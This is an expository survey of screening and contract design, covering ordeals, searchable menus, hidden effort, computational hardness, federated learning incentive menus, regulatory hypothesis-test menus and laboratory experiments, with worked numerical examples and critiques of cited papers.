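Yang proves that ordeals are useless if agents who are better at the productive task also tend to find the ordeals easier. The proof can't assume that tasks rise with type, because an ordeal might make some other order possible. He shows that under this correlation ordeals can help only with upward constraints, and that the principal can ignore those constraints if a larger task that creates more surplus for one type also does so for every higher type. A test for faked ability was worthless in the standard problem for a similar reason. An employer with no competitors may therefore have no reason to require burdensome educational credentials if able applicants find both the work and the education easier. If the correlation is negative, there are payoffs for which the best menu must include ordeals.

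*Searchable Menus*, by Yang and Dworczak (2026), restricts the menu instead of the types. A menu is searchable if we can order its items so that an agent who compares only neighbouring items, and moves whenever one is better, always ends at its best choice. The menu with crossing costs and rewards of 2, 3 and 4 fails this test when we order its items by task. An agent of type 3 that starts at the largest task gets 0 and would also get 0 from the next item, so it stays, although item 1 would give it 2.

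A finite menu is searchable if and only if everyone who prefers the third option to the second also prefers the second to the first, and so on through the menu. Under single crossing, this nesting condition holds for every menu once we drop the items that nobody wants and list the rest by task. When agents differ in several characteristics, the condition rules out many menus, and the best remaining ones are much simpler.

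If a seller of n goods must use a searchable menu, and buyers value a bundle at the sum of their values for its goods, the seller needs at most n priced options. Each option offers at least as much of every good as the one before, and the last contains all the goods. This holds for any distribution of values with full support, a density and finite means. If the menu need not be searchable, even two goods may require infinitely many options. When a principal allocates a single good and can use both money and ordeals, the best searchable menu has one way to get the good, and a principal who cares only about profit uses no ordeals. For income taxes, if preferences vary enough, a schedule is searchable if and only if marginal tax rates never fall as income rises.

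This simplicity may greatly reduce the seller's revenue. Yang and Dworczak cite a result by Hart and Nisan that, for any fixed number of options, there are distributions of values for which every menu with that many options earns only a tiny fraction of the highest possible revenue. Since the best searchable menu never needs more than n options, its revenue can be just as low in such cases.

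## Does the ordering still work when effort is hidden?

A principal who sees the result of the work but not the effort behind it must still ask more efficient types for at least as much effort as less efficient ones. But this ordering is no longer enough, because some assignments that follow it have no payments that support them, even when the types satisfy single crossing.

Suppose the principal can pay only for outcomes, as under moral hazard. A brand that hires someone to promote its products online, for example, can count sales but not hours of work. The agent now makes two choices. It picks a contract from the menu, and then it decides how hard to work. Write T_j(e) for the expected payment from contract j at effort e, and e_i for the effort the principal wants from type i. Incentive compatibility becomes

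T_i(e_i) − c_i e_i ≥ T_j(e) − c_i e, for every contract j and every effort e.

Alon, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen (2021), in *Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort*, give an example with two equally likely types. Type 1 has a cost of 4 per unit of effort and type 2 a cost of 1. An agent can supply 0, 1, 3 or 10 units, with these results:

| Effort | No result (worth 0) | Fair result (worth 10) | Good result (worth 30) |
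|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The principal wants 1 unit from type 1 and 10 units from type 2. Contract 1 pays 4 for a fair result and nothing otherwise, while contract 2 pays 14 for a good result and nothing otherwise. The agent's expected payoffs are:

| | Effort 0 | Effort 1 | Effort 3 | Effort 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
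| Type 1, contract 1 | 0 | 0 | −10 | −40 |
| Type 1, contract 2 | 0 | −4 | −5 | −26 |
| Type 2, contract 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | −10 |
| Type 2, contract 2 | 0 | −1 | 4 | 4 |

Neither type can gain by departing from the principal's plan, and she earns 11 on average. If she could see effort, she could get the same work from type 2 for 13, because the 9 extra units cost it 9. With hidden effort, a payment of 13 fails because type 2 would supply only 3 units, get paid half the time, and earn 3.5 on average instead of 3.

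The participation constraint holds automatically here because the model assumes limited liability, meaning payments can't be negative. An agent can therefore always take a contract, do nothing and lose nothing.

The proof that tasks must rise with type still works. Each type could take the other's contract and supply the effort it calls for, so the earlier pair of inequalities holds with expected payments in place of rewards. The reward bounds also remain necessary. In the example, expected pay must rise by 9 to 36 from type 1 to type 2, and it rises by 10. However, pay need not rise with the value of the outcome. Dütting and colleagues point out that the best contract may pay less for a better outcome even when the agent has no private type.

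### When the right order is not enough

Now suppose the principal wants 3 units from both types. If she could see effort, she could get this by offering 12 for 3 units and nothing for any other amount, but it is impossible when effort is hidden.

This is because 3 units of effort are equally likely to produce a fair or a good result. Under any contract, expected pay for 3 units is therefore halfway between the pay for 1 unit and the pay for 10, so going from 1 to 3 raises expected pay by as much as going from 3 to 10. Type 1 needs a raise of at least 8 to supply 3 units instead of 1, and type 2 stops at 3 only if going on to 10 raises its expected pay by at most 7.

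Offering two contracts doesn't help. The contracts must pay the same on average for 3 units, or both types would take the one that pays more. Type 2 can then take type 1's contract and supply 10 units, which raises its pay by at least 8 at a cost of 7.

The principal could get 3 units from either type alone. Pay for a good result would have to exceed pay for a fair one by between 4 and 14 for type 2, and by between 16 and 56 for type 1.

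Alon and colleagues turn this into a general test. Imagine a deviation plan that tells each type, possibly at random, which type to claim to be and how much effort to supply. Payments that support an assignment exist if and only if no such plan has both of these properties:

1. For every type, the agents who claim to be that type produce each outcome at least as often as honest agents of that type would.
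2. The plan's total cost, added up over the types, is strictly lower than the cost of honesty.

In the example, honest agents bear a total cost of 3 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 15. Under the deviation plan, type 1 supplies 1 unit, type 2 supplies 10, and each claims to be either type with equal probability. The principal sees fair and good results equally often from each reported type, just as she would if everyone were honest, but the agents' total cost is 14.

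The test resembles the earlier one in which types pass their tasks around in a circle, except that agents can now also switch to effort levels the principal assigned to nobody. If each effort level has its own outcome, the test reduces to monotonicity. If there is only one type, it reduces to a result that Dütting and colleagues credit to Hermalin and Katz: the principal can induce an action unless some mix of other actions produces the same outcomes at a lower average cost.

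The trouble in the example arises because the principal can't set the expected pay for each of four effort levels separately with only three outcomes. *A Reduction from Multi-Parameter to Single-Parameter Bayesian Contract Design* (Castiglioni, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that this trouble disappears if no effort level's outcome probabilities are a weighted sum of the others', with negative weights allowed, and the principal may fine agents as well as pay them. She can then choose outcome payments that set each effort level's expected reward separately, which is as good as seeing the effort when agents are risk-neutral. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that a single contract then earns as much as any menu, but leave open whether either condition is enough alone.

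### What remains of virtual cost

Alon and colleagues show that, with a continuum of types, the earlier profit formula still applies to any assignment of efforts that payments can support. The principal can therefore start by choosing the best effort for each type at its virtual cost, but payments that support those efforts may not exist.

The chosen efforts pass the test if costs are uniformly distributed between zero and some upper limit and the costliest type is too expensive to employ. Virtual cost is then exactly twice actual cost. If the efforts failed the test, some deviation plan would produce at least the same outcomes at a lower total cost, and therefore a lower total virtual cost. No such plan can exist, because the principal chose the efforts that are best at virtual cost.

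This argument fails for other distributions. If costs are exponentially distributed, for example, the virtual cost of an agent with cost c is c + e^c − 1. When agents with costs 1 and 2 supply 2 and 3 units, their total cost is 8 and their total virtual cost is about 30.6. If they supply 7 and 1 units instead, the total cost rises to 9 but the total virtual cost falls to about 27.4.

### One task, done or not done

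The ordering works fully again when the agent's only choice is whether to make an effort. *Matching Tasks to Agents* (Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi, 2026) studies a principal with one task and several agents who might do it. Each agent privately knows its cost of effort c and its probability of success p. Success is worth 1 to the principal, who pays only for success.

An agent that gets the task with a promised payment of α makes the effort if αp ≥ c, or

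α ≥ c/p.

Bollini and colleagues call c/p the critical value. It plays the same role as the ratio of cost to value of reward in the earlier case where both were private. Suppose an agent gets the task with probability x, and let β be x times the promised payment. The agent's expected payoff is pβ − cx, and dividing by p gives β − (c/p)x. This has the same form as R − c_i x, except that x is now the probability of getting the task instead of the amount of work. Therefore, x must never rise with the critical value.

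An agent that has made a false report can wait to see the payment before deciding whether to work. Bollini and colleagues address this problem by showing that the principal loses nothing if each agent's payment depends only on its own report. The agent then learns nothing from seeing the payment. It also has few ways to exploit someone else's contract. It can only work or not work, and not working pays nothing, so the intermediate effort levels that caused the failure above don't exist.

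The principal still cares about p separately, which can put her preferences out of order. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be one of these two types:

| | Cost | Chance of success | Critical value | Total gain | Gain after extra rents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable type | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Cheap type | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The principal would rather give the task to the reliable type, even after counting the 0.10 in extra rent this requires. But the cheap type has the lower critical value, so it must get the task at least as often as the reliable type. She therefore has to iron, valuing both types at the average, 0.42. If a rival agent is worth 0.43 to her, the rival gets the task whichever type this agent is.

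In general, the best mechanism gives the task to the agent with the highest ironed value, or to nobody if no ironed value is positive. The principal can also pay the winner the highest critical value it could have reported and still won. Each agent then does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report, and the principal's expected profit stays the same.

### What private information can cost her

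With N agents and K possible types for each, Bollini and colleagues prove that the best mechanism earns at least 1/(NK) of what the principal would earn if she could see every agent's type. Their proof uses a very crude mechanism. For each agent and type, the principal multiplies the total gain by the probability of the type. She picks the agent and type with the largest product and offers only that agent a payment equal to that type's critical value. The full-information profit is at most the sum of all NK products, so the largest product is at least 1/(NK) of that profit.

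This is a worst-case figure. In the example with a single agent and two types, the guarantee is one half, but the principal earns 0.42 out of a possible 0.47, or 89%. The guarantee can't be improved by much, because for any N and K there is a case in which she earns at most 8/(NK) of the full-information profit. With ten agents and ten types each, she is guaranteed 1% of that profit and, in the worst case, earns at most 8%. In the bad cases, higher-cost types create gains that the principal could keep if she observed types, but the rents she would have to pay lower-cost types cancel those gains exactly.

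### Several tasks, and no best mechanism

With several tasks, each type has a critical value for each task, and the order of the types by critical value may differ between tasks. Bollini and colleagues show that the principal may then have no best mechanism.

The example has two agents and two tasks. Each agent is strong with probability 99% and weak with probability 1%. A strong agent always succeeds at task 1, at a cost of 0.25, and can't do task 2. A weak agent succeeds at either task 10% of the time, at a cost of 0.01 for task 1 and 0.2 for task 2.

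The principal wants a strong agent to do task 1 for a payment of 0.25. A weak agent that claims to be strong gains 0.1 × 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.015. She would gladly pay it 0.015 to tell the truth, but she can pay only for success. So she uses task 2 as a lottery ticket that is worthless to strong agents. An agent that admits to being weak gets task 2 with a small probability ε and a promised payment L, where

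ε(0.1L − 0.2) = 0.015.

For a task worth 1, the prize L is 17 if ε is 1% and 1,502 if ε is 0.01%. The agent's expected gain is the same in both cases, but each attempt at task 2 costs 0.2 and produces only 0.1 on average, so the principal prefers rarer attempts and a larger prize. For small enough ε she earns more than 0.749, compared with 0.743 if she never uses task 2. Lowering ε further always earns her slightly more, but at zero the lottery disappears and weak agents lie again.

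For any fixed number of agents, Bollini and colleagues give an algorithm that brings the principal's profit arbitrarily close to its upper limit, which she can't reach exactly.

### How hard the best menu is to find

Dütting and colleagues explain that without private types, the principal can find the best contract by solving one linear program for each action. Alon and colleagues show that when agents have a private cost per unit of effort, a linear program can still check a given assignment of effort levels to types and find its cheapest payments. The difficulty is the number of assignments, which monotonicity greatly reduces. With 20 types and 4 effort levels, only 1,771 of about 1.1 trillion assignments are monotone. For any fixed number of effort levels, the principal can check all the monotone assignments in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some power of the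 number of types.

Castiglioni and colleagues rule out the fast method that Alon and colleagues had hoped to find for any number of effort levels. That hope came from auctions, where problems with one private parameter are usually much easier than those with many. Castiglioni and colleagues convert any problem in which types differ arbitrarily in costs and outcome probabilities into one where types differ only in cost per unit of effort. A problem with n actions, m outcomes and K types becomes one with nK + 1 actions, m + 1 outcomes and K + 1 types.

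The conversion puts every type's actions on one common list and uses extreme differences in scale to keep the types apart. Number the types from the cheapest, and give type k a cost parameter of 2^(kl), where l is large. Each action meant for type k produces its original outcomes 2^(−kl) times as often, and requires 2^(−2kl) times as much effort. For type k, both expected pay and cost then shrink by the same factor, so it ranks its own actions as before. Actions meant for cheaper types cost it far too much relative to their pay, and actions meant for costlier types almost never pay. (Agents do sometimes stray from their own actions, and much of the proof deals with this.)

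The one-parameter version is also hard, because the general problem can be converted into it. Finding a menu guaranteed to earn even 1% of the best menu's profit is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP. This holds even when virtual costs are in the right order, so ironing isn't the source of the difficulty. It also suggests that the method for uniform costs can't work for all such distributions, since it would then solve the problem quickly. The fast algorithm for a fixed number of effort levels doesn't contradict this result, because the conversion multiplies the number of actions by the number of types.

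Having only one parameter does help if the principal will accept a fixed loss instead of a percentage loss. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli (2025), in *Single-dimensional Contract Design*, consider a single contract for all types. Agents with similar costs respond to similar incentives, so the principal can sort them into a limited number of groups and treat each group as one type. For any fixed loss, this takes polynomial time, which is impossible in the general problem unless P = NP. But the time grows quickly as the permitted loss shrinks, and Bernasconi and colleagues prove that no method can entirely avoid this growth. Their method is compatible with the hardness result of Castiglioni and colleagues because the hard cases involve such small profits that a principal who offers nothing is already within a small fixed amount of the best.

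Bernasconi and colleagues also study a principal who doesn't know how common each type is and must learn this by hiring one agent after another. If payments are bounded and costs aren't too concentrated, her total loss from learning over T agents grows roughly as T^(3/4), so her average loss per agent goes to zero. They report that in the general problem, the exponent approaches 1 as the number of outcomes grows.

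### How much a menu gains over a single contract

A principal can earn far more from a menu of contracts than from a single contract offered to every type. *The Power of Menus in Contract Design* (Guruganesh, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) gives examples with three types where the ratio of menu profit to single-contract profit grows in proportion to the number of actions. With two actions, the ratio can still grow with the logarithm of the number of types.

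When types differ only in cost per unit of effort, Castiglioni and colleagues find that the largest possible ratio is proportional to the number of actions n, however many types there are. In their example, the principal uses the menu to identify each type by paying it for a different outcome that has no value in itself. A single contract would have to pay for all these outcomes, and agents would switch to actions that trigger many of the payments without producing more value. They prove that the ratio in this example is at least n/24, a bound that is uninformative for problems with fewer than 24 actions.

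Lotteries over contracts can increase profit again. The agent picks a lottery, sees which contract it has drawn and then chooses its effort. Guruganesh and colleagues show that with K types and a similar number of actions, the best menu of lotteries can earn on the order of K times as much as the best ordinary menu. The best menu of lotteries is also easier to find, since it can be computed in polynomial time. But if agents choose only between working and not working, and every contract pays a fixed share of the value produced, lotteries can raise profit by at most a constant factor.

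*Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection* (Liu, 2025) studies two types of agent who can choose any probability distribution over outputs. Contracts pay in proportion to the effort that each output requires, and Liu calls the rate of pay the contract's power. In the best menu, the efficient type's contract never has more power than the inefficient type's, although the efficient type still supplies at least as much effort. If required effort rises ever faster with output, a single contract is best exactly when a principal who could see types would give the efficient type at least as much power as the inefficient type. This is much like pooling when tasks are out of order. If she would give the efficient type less power, she has to separate the types by withholding the full reward for some high outputs from the inefficient type or for some low outputs from the efficient type.

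## How are these menus used in federated learning and statistical testing, and do the proofs hold?

Federated learning lets many devices or organisations train a shared machine-learning model. A central server sends out the current model, each participant trains it locally on its own data, and the server combines their updates without seeing that data.

Training uses computing power, energy and bandwidth, while everyone benefits from the finished model, so participants have a reason to do as little as possible. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025), in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, describe free riders who contribute no data and send back the model they received, sometimes with a little noise to disguise it. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (2026) studies payments that depend on what all participants contribute. A menu addresses a different problem.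 The server doesn't know how good each participant's data are or how much training costs them, so it can post pairs of effort and reward and let participants choose.

Papers on such menus usually take their lemmas from screening theory. The lemmas about order mostly still hold in these applications. Mistakes are more common in the later steps of deriving which constraints bind and how much to pay.

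### Computing speed as the task

An early example comes from Kang, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *Incentive Design for Efficient Federated Learning in Mobile Networks*. The participants are phone owners, and an owner's type is the quality of its data. Better data need fewer rounds of local training, called iterations. Each item specifies a processor speed and a reward. If type i needs k_i iterations, and each uses energy e at the chosen speed, the owner's payoff is

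R − k_i e − E,

where E is the energy needed to send the update. This is the basic screening model with k_i as the cost parameter and e as the task. E is the same for everyone, so it doesn't change which type is hardest to recruit.

Kang and colleagues state that speeds and rewards rise with type, that type 1's participation condition implies the others, and that the downward constraints between neighbouring types can replace all the incentive constraints. They cite an earlier paper for the proofs. All three results hold here if the speeds are in order and the downward constraints bind. They correctly solve the problem without the order condition and then check the order.

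The paper also wrongly says that the order holds automatically if the types are uniformly distributed. Suppose three equally common types need 30, 29 and 10 iterations. Their virtual costs are 32, 48 and 10, so the server does best when type 1 runs faster than type 2. Equal gaps between types don't guarantee the right order either, because the server benefits from speed only through the time saved, and speed saves less time on an owner that needs fewer iterations. Suppose two equally common types need 11 and 10 iterations, and training takes two-thirds of the available time at the best speed for the better type. The server then does best when the worse type runs about 2% faster than the better one. The check is necessary even in these cases. When it fails, the paper recommends an algorithm that replaces the part of the list that is out of order.

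The simplified problem also mistakenly requires every type's participation condition to hold with equality. Combined with binding downward constraints, this would mean that only the top type does any work. The reward formula that follows is correct because it uses equality only for type 1.

The simulation has 100 data owners of ten equally common types, who train a model to recognise handwritten digits. A graph of four of the types shows that each does best with the menu item designed for it. This confirms the menu's arithmetic but doesn't test how real owners would behave, because the simulated owners are assumed to choose optimally, as are the participants in the other federated learning simulations below.

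### Adding a joining time

Poor data in the early rounds of training can do lasting damage to a model, even if better data arrive later. Researchers call these rounds critical learning periods. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Carpe Diem*, therefore add a joining time to each item, along with effort and pay. Pay consists of a salary r and a bonus θhe, where θ is the client's capability, e its effort and h a bonus rate that is highest in the first round. Effort costs the client δe²/2. The model also assumes that joining costs the client βr in time, with β above 1, so the client's payoff is

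θhe − δe²/2 − (β − 1)r.

Clients choose their own effort, and the best choice is e = θh/δ. The payoff then becomes

θ²h²/(2δ) − (β − 1)r.

The bonus depends on the client's true capability, θ, which the server can't see. If the server instead used the capability named in the chosen item, no menu could separate the clients, because they have the same effort costs and would all place the same value on any given item. If the server can measure output, θe, it can fix this by paying h per unit of output, which doesn't require knowing θ.

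With this repair, the client's payoff has the same form as the payoff of a buyer who values a good at θ² per unit, where the quantity is h²/(2δ) and the price is (β − 1)r. Effort no longer appears as a separate term, so the usual chain of lemmas applies to the two remaining terms.

The monotonicity lemma holds. Adding the incentive conditions for types k and j gives

(θ_k² − θ_j²)(h_k² − h_j²) ≥ 0,

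so a more capable client must have at least as high a bonus rate. During the critical period, this means joining no later than a less capable one. After it, the bonus rate is constant, so clients can join in any order.

Type 1's participation condition implies those of the other types, because a more capable client gains more from any bonus rate. The proof that the neighbouring constraints imply the distant ones is also sound, and it explicitly uses the order of the bonus rates.

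Nguyen and colleagues treat this condition as necessary but not sufficient. They impose the order in the final problem and search through the possible joining times. With ten types and 25 rounds, there are about 95 trillion lists of joining times, but only 131 million are in order. The simulation has ten critical rounds, and the other 15 all carry the same bonus rate, so the ordered lists produce only 184,756 different lists of bonus rates.

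### Where the salary formula goes wrong

The closed-form salaries don't follow from the model. In the standard problem, the principal lowers type 1's pay until its participation condition binds. In this model, a higher salary hurts both the server and the client, because the client's time cost rises by more than the salary does. To bring type 1's payoff down to zero, the server would have to raise that type's salary, which it has no reason to do.

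The same problem affects the salary increases from one type to the next. Incentive compatibility allows a range for each increase, and the paper's formula uses the largest value. That would be right for a seller, who receives the price, but the server pays the salary, so the formula should use the smallest.

Suppose two types have capabilities of 1 and 2 and squared bonus rates of 1 and 2. Let δ = 1 and β = 3, as in the paper's simulations.

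| | Salary from the formula | Client's payoff | Lowest salary that works | Client's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Type 2 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 3.5 |

Both menus are incentive compatible and have the same joining times and efforts, but the server and both clients prefer the lower salaries. If salaries could be negative, everyone would gain from lowering them further, and there would be no best menu. The model needs a time cost that depends on the client's joining time, not its salary. The usual argument that the constraints bind would then work.

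In the simulations, a server with a budget of 30 earns about 266 when it knows every client's type and 311 when it doesn't. This also suggests a problem, because a server that knows the types could always post the menu it would have used without that knowledge, so it should never earn less. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to a greedy allocation that spends a small budget on the most capable clients. But their full-information solution also raises every client's salary until its payoff is zero, which wastes part of the budget.

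The paper reports that its menu earns the server up to 7.2% more than a contract that ignores time and up to 23.1% more than a fixed price per unit of effort. In a separate test with ten clients and two image datasets, training under the menu reaches the target accuracy in about 20 rounds, compared with 61 under a conventional scheme. The clients in this test join early because the paper assumes they respond rationally to the menu. The result is therefore evidence that good data are valuable early on, but it doesn't show that the menu would lead real clients to join at the intended times.

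### When the third term stays

If the server sets effort and joining time separately, the order results can change. Suppose two types have costs of 2 and 1 per unit of effort, and joining one round earlier adds a cost of 1 for either type.

| | Item 1: effort 1, three rounds early, reward 5 | Item 2: effort 2, no early rounds, reward 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (cost 2) | 0 | −0.5 |
| Type 2 (cost 1) | 1 | 1.5 |

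Each type prefers its own item, yet the efficient type joins later and earns a smaller reward. Effort still has to rise with type, because it is the only part of the job whose cost differs between the two types. The reward has to rise with type only after we subtract the cost of joining early, which is the same for both. If that cost also differed, there might be no single way to order the types, and comparing only neighbouring types might no longer be enough.

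### Adding renegotiation

Tan, Tang and Yu (2025), in *A Renegotiable contract-theoretic incentive mechanism for Federated learning*, let the server revise its menu during training. The server starts with a guess about how common each type is, observes how the data owners behave, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and proposes new terms. An owner who refuses them keeps the original contract.

An owner's payoff is θ_k R minus the cost of its effort. The paper makes two errors in calculating this payoff when an owner takes another type's item. Its definition of incentive compatibility multiplies the reward by the other type's θ instead of the owner's. Its proofs use the correct θ but the other type's cost, which matters only if owners have different costs per unit of effort. In that case, the types rank by the ratio of cost to θ, as an earlier section showed. An owner with θ = 2 and a unit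 cost of 3 then ranks below one with θ = 1 and a unit cost of 1, although the paper ranks it higher.

As printed, the reward formula gives every type the same reward, because it adds up the steps for all types instead of stopping at the type it is for. The algorithm uses another formula, based on each type's contribution to the total expected payment. That contribution is useful for choosing efforts, but it isn't what the type should receive. For two types with θ equal to 1 and 2, efforts of 4 and 6, and a common cost of 1 per unit, the algorithm pays 6 for either item, so both types choose the one with less effort. Adding up the steps correctly gives rewards of 4 and 5, which give neither type a reason to switch from its own item.

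Renegotiation creates a further problem that Tan and colleagues don't analyse. Suppose two equally common types have costs of 3 and 2 per unit of work, and x units are worth 12x − x² to the server. The best fixed menu offers 4 units for 12 and 5 units for 14. Halfway through training, the server treats everyone who took the smaller job as having a unit cost of 3. It can then gain by offering them 4.5 units for 13.6, and an owner with a unit cost of 3 gains too.

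But an owner with a cost of 2 can anticipate this. If it takes the smaller job, it gets 4 per round in the first half and 4.6 in the second, compared with 4 throughout from the item meant for it. The original menu therefore no longer separates the types. The right to refuse new terms doesn't help, because the owner wants to accept them.

The experiments simulate 45 owners of ten types over 50 rounds, with renegotiation after round 25. Total utility is 0.6% to 28% higher than under a fixed contract, depending on the dataset and how the data are divided. The simulated owners don't hide their types in anticipation of a better offer, so the experiments don't measure how much utility would be lost if they did.

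### Two private parameters reduced to one

Companies that run AI models for users can also offer menus. Zhan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Matching-with-Contracts for the AI-RAN Market*, study mobile network operators that sell AI processing close to the user. Each item promises a maximum delay L for a price P. A user's payoff is

αq − βL − P + the expected refund for late service,

where q is the quality of the service. The user privately knows α, how much it values quality, and β, how much it dislikes delay.

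All of an operator's items have the same quality, so αq cancels when a user compares two of them. Users with the same β therefore rank the items the same way, even if they differ in α. For any given β, the participation condition is hardest to meet for the lowest α, so Zhan and colleagues check it only for that α. If each parameter has eight possible values, this reduces 64 types and 4,096 conditions to 8 types and 64 conditions.

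The standard method then applies, with waiting as the task and a lower price as the reward. Users who mind delay less accept longer waits. If the operator's preferred delays don't follow this order, the algorithm re-solves the problem for the affected types until they do.

The reduction guarantees that every user is willing to participate, but it doesn't show that the operator should serve everyone. Suppose quality is 1.5, α is either 1 or 2, and delay and costs are negligible. The operator can sell to everyone at a price of 1.5 or only to users with the higher α at a price of 3. If more than half of the users have the higher α, the operator earns more by selling only to them.

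Competition causes another difficulty because α no longer cancels when a user compares operators with different qualities. The simulation avoids this problem because all three operators have the same quality. With 90 users, the proposed method earns the operators at least 56.8% more in total than the best of three alternatives. With 30 users, when there is little congestion, it earns about 6% less than the best alternative.

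### Menus of hypothesis tests

*Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) applies screening to a regulator's decision whether to approve products such as new drugs. A firm doesn't know whether its product works, and its type is its private belief q that the product is ineffective.

The firm chooses an item with a threshold τ, a reward R and an entry cost C. It pays C, a trial produces a p-value, and the regulator approves the product and pays R if the p-value is at most τ. An ineffective product passes with probability τ. An effective one passes with a higher probability b(τ), called the power of the test. The firm's expected payoff is

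q(Rτ − C) + (1 − q)(Rb(τ) − C) = [Rb(τ) − C] − q R[b(τ) − τ].

The payoff is linear in q because the firm is risk-neutral and q only sets the weights on two possible cases. It has the same form as R − c_i x in the basic model, with the belief q in place of the cost parameter and R[b(τ) − τ] in place of the task. The latter is the firm's stake in its product, meaning how much more the firm expects to receive if the product works than if it doesn't.

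Incentive compatibility therefore requires more optimistic firms to have larger stakes, but it doesn't directly restrict the thresholds. The regulator can choose the best threshold for each type, adjust the reward to put the stakes in order and then set the entry cost so that each firm prefers its own item. The third term leaves the regulator free to choose the threshold on statistical grounds.

The main theorem describes every menu that separates the types strictly. It treats each type's payoff from its own item as a curve over q. When the types fill an interval and the curve is smooth, the curve must be strictly convex, fall with q and never go below zero. Each item is then a tangent to the curve. A tangent to a strictly convex curve lies below it except where they touch, so every other type gets less from that item than from its own. Because the curve falls, only the most pessimistic firm's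 participation condition needs checking. The proof covers all pairs of types and works in both directions, so it has none of the gaps found in the federated learning papers.

### Why separation costs almost nothing

Shi and colleagues measure the cost of screening relative to a single contract, the one meant for the most pessimistic firm. That contract is a straight line in q. The regulator can use a slightly bent curve just above the line, so firms gain almost nothing extra.

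One of the paper's examples has five types and requires that at most a quarter of each type's approvals be false. The table uses that example's thresholds, with rewards and entry costs chosen to keep the stakes nearly equal.

| Belief that the product is ineffective | Threshold | Reward | Entry cost | Stake | Expected payoff | Payoff from the single contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.02 | 100 | 5.78 | 12.6 | 0 | 0 |
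| 0.6 | 0.07 | 51.39 | 7.41 | 12.7 | 1.27 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 36.19 | 10.37 | 12.8 | 2.54 | 2.52 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 34.28 | 16.94 | 12.9 | 3.83 | 3.78 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 61.95 | 49.82 | 13.0 | 5.12 | 5.04 |

If the types are equally common, the menu gives firms only 0.03 more on average than the single contract. Setting the stakes closer together would make this extra amount as small as the regulator likes. It can't be zero if firms must strictly prefer their own items, since equal stakes would leave them indifferent.

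The menu approves 62% of the effective products, and about a quarter of its approvals are false. A single threshold of 0.18 for everyone has a similar share of false approvals but approves only 53% of the effective products.

In the standard problem, the principal gives up some efficiency to reduce rents, but here the regulator fixes the thresholds on statistical grounds and uses money only to sort the firms. The firms still earn an information rent of about 2.5 on average, though they would earn nearly all of it under the single contract too. The calculation assumes that the regulator receives the entry costs. If firms spent that money on longer trials instead, the regulator would pay the larger expected rewards without that income to offset them.

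### When the regulator cannot set the reward

The market often determines what an approved product is worth. With a fixed reward, the stakes depend only on the test. If the reward is 100 for every item in the example, the stakes are 12.6, 24.7, 35.4, 37.6 and 21.0, from the most pessimistic firm to the most optimistic. The stakes drop at the last item because its threshold of 0.74 is so lenient that an ineffective product is almost as likely to pass as an effective one. No entry costs can make this menu work, because the stakes must rise with the firm's optimism.

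Shi and colleagues find that, with a continuum of types and a fixed reward, separation works only while loosening the threshold slightly raises the power by more than it raises the false approval rate. In this example, that limits thresholds to about 0.31. Within this limit, the reward and the thresholds determine the entry costs, and the regulator can no longer make the cost of screening arbitrarily small. If the market pays the reward, though, the regulator can charge optimistic firms higher entry costs and profit from the menu.

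The regulator also has to know the power of the test. Shi and colleagues study what happens to a fixed-reward menu when the effect of a working product differs from what the regulator assumed. The share of false approvals barely exceeds the limit if the true effect is larger, but can exceed it by a lot if the true effect is smaller, especially on items meant for optimistic firms. They recommend designing the menu for the smallest plausible effect.

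## Do people choose the items meant for them, and are short menus good enough?

In laboratory tests, roughly three quarters of the agents who face a separating menu take the item meant for them. Most of the others take the item below it or refuse the whole menu. Both are easy to do because the optimal menu leaves each type indifferent between its own item and its next best choice. A two-item menu gives agents fewer wrong choices, and in some settings it keeps most of the gain from a full menu.

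The principal loses far more from some errors than from others. In the running example with three equally likely types, she loses 1 if a type 3 agent takes item 2, 2 if a type 2 agent takes item 1, and 19.25 if a type 1 agent takes no item.

### Three experiments

Hoppe and Schmitz (2013), in *Do Sellers Offer Menus of Contracts to Separate Buyer Types?*, recruited 954 students in Cologne, each of whom played one round. A seller could offer good A, a lesser good B, or both at separate prices. Half of the buyers valued A at 100 and B at 40, and the other half valued A at 40 and B at 30. The seller's best menu offers A at 90 and B at 30. A high-value buyer then gains 10 from either good, and a low-value buyer gains nothing from B.

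In *Hidden information, bargaining power, and efficiency* (Cabrales, Charness and Villeval, 2011), principals picked one of six ready-made menus, each with a high-effort and a low-effort item. The basic version had 20 principals and 20 agents, half of them efficient, who played 40 rounds with changing partners. Under the menu that theory predicts, an efficient agent earns 210 points from high effort and 200 from low effort. An inefficient agent earns 145 from low effort, and any agent gets 125 by refusing.

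*The Impact of Information Sharing on Supply Chain Performance* (Inderfurth, Sadrieh and Voigt, 2008) reports the third experiment, in which 24 fixed pairs of suppliers and buyers traded for 20 rounds. The supplier wants large orders, but only the buyer knows the cost of storing them. The buyer could first send a true or false message about its cost. The supplier then stated how likely it thought each cost was, and a computer worked out the best menu, so every offer was a separating menu. The software set the menu so that each buyer earned 0.1 more from the item meant for it than from the next best choice, out of earnings of at least 80.

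| | Offers that were separating menus | Agents who took their own item | Least efficient agents who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoppe and Schmitz | 63% | 72% | 28% |
| Cabrales and colleagues, basic version | 85% | about 73% | 25% |
| Inderfurth and colleagues | all, by design | 79% | 34% |

In the last two columns, the first row covers all menus and the second covers only separating menus. Low-value buyers count as the least efficient agents.

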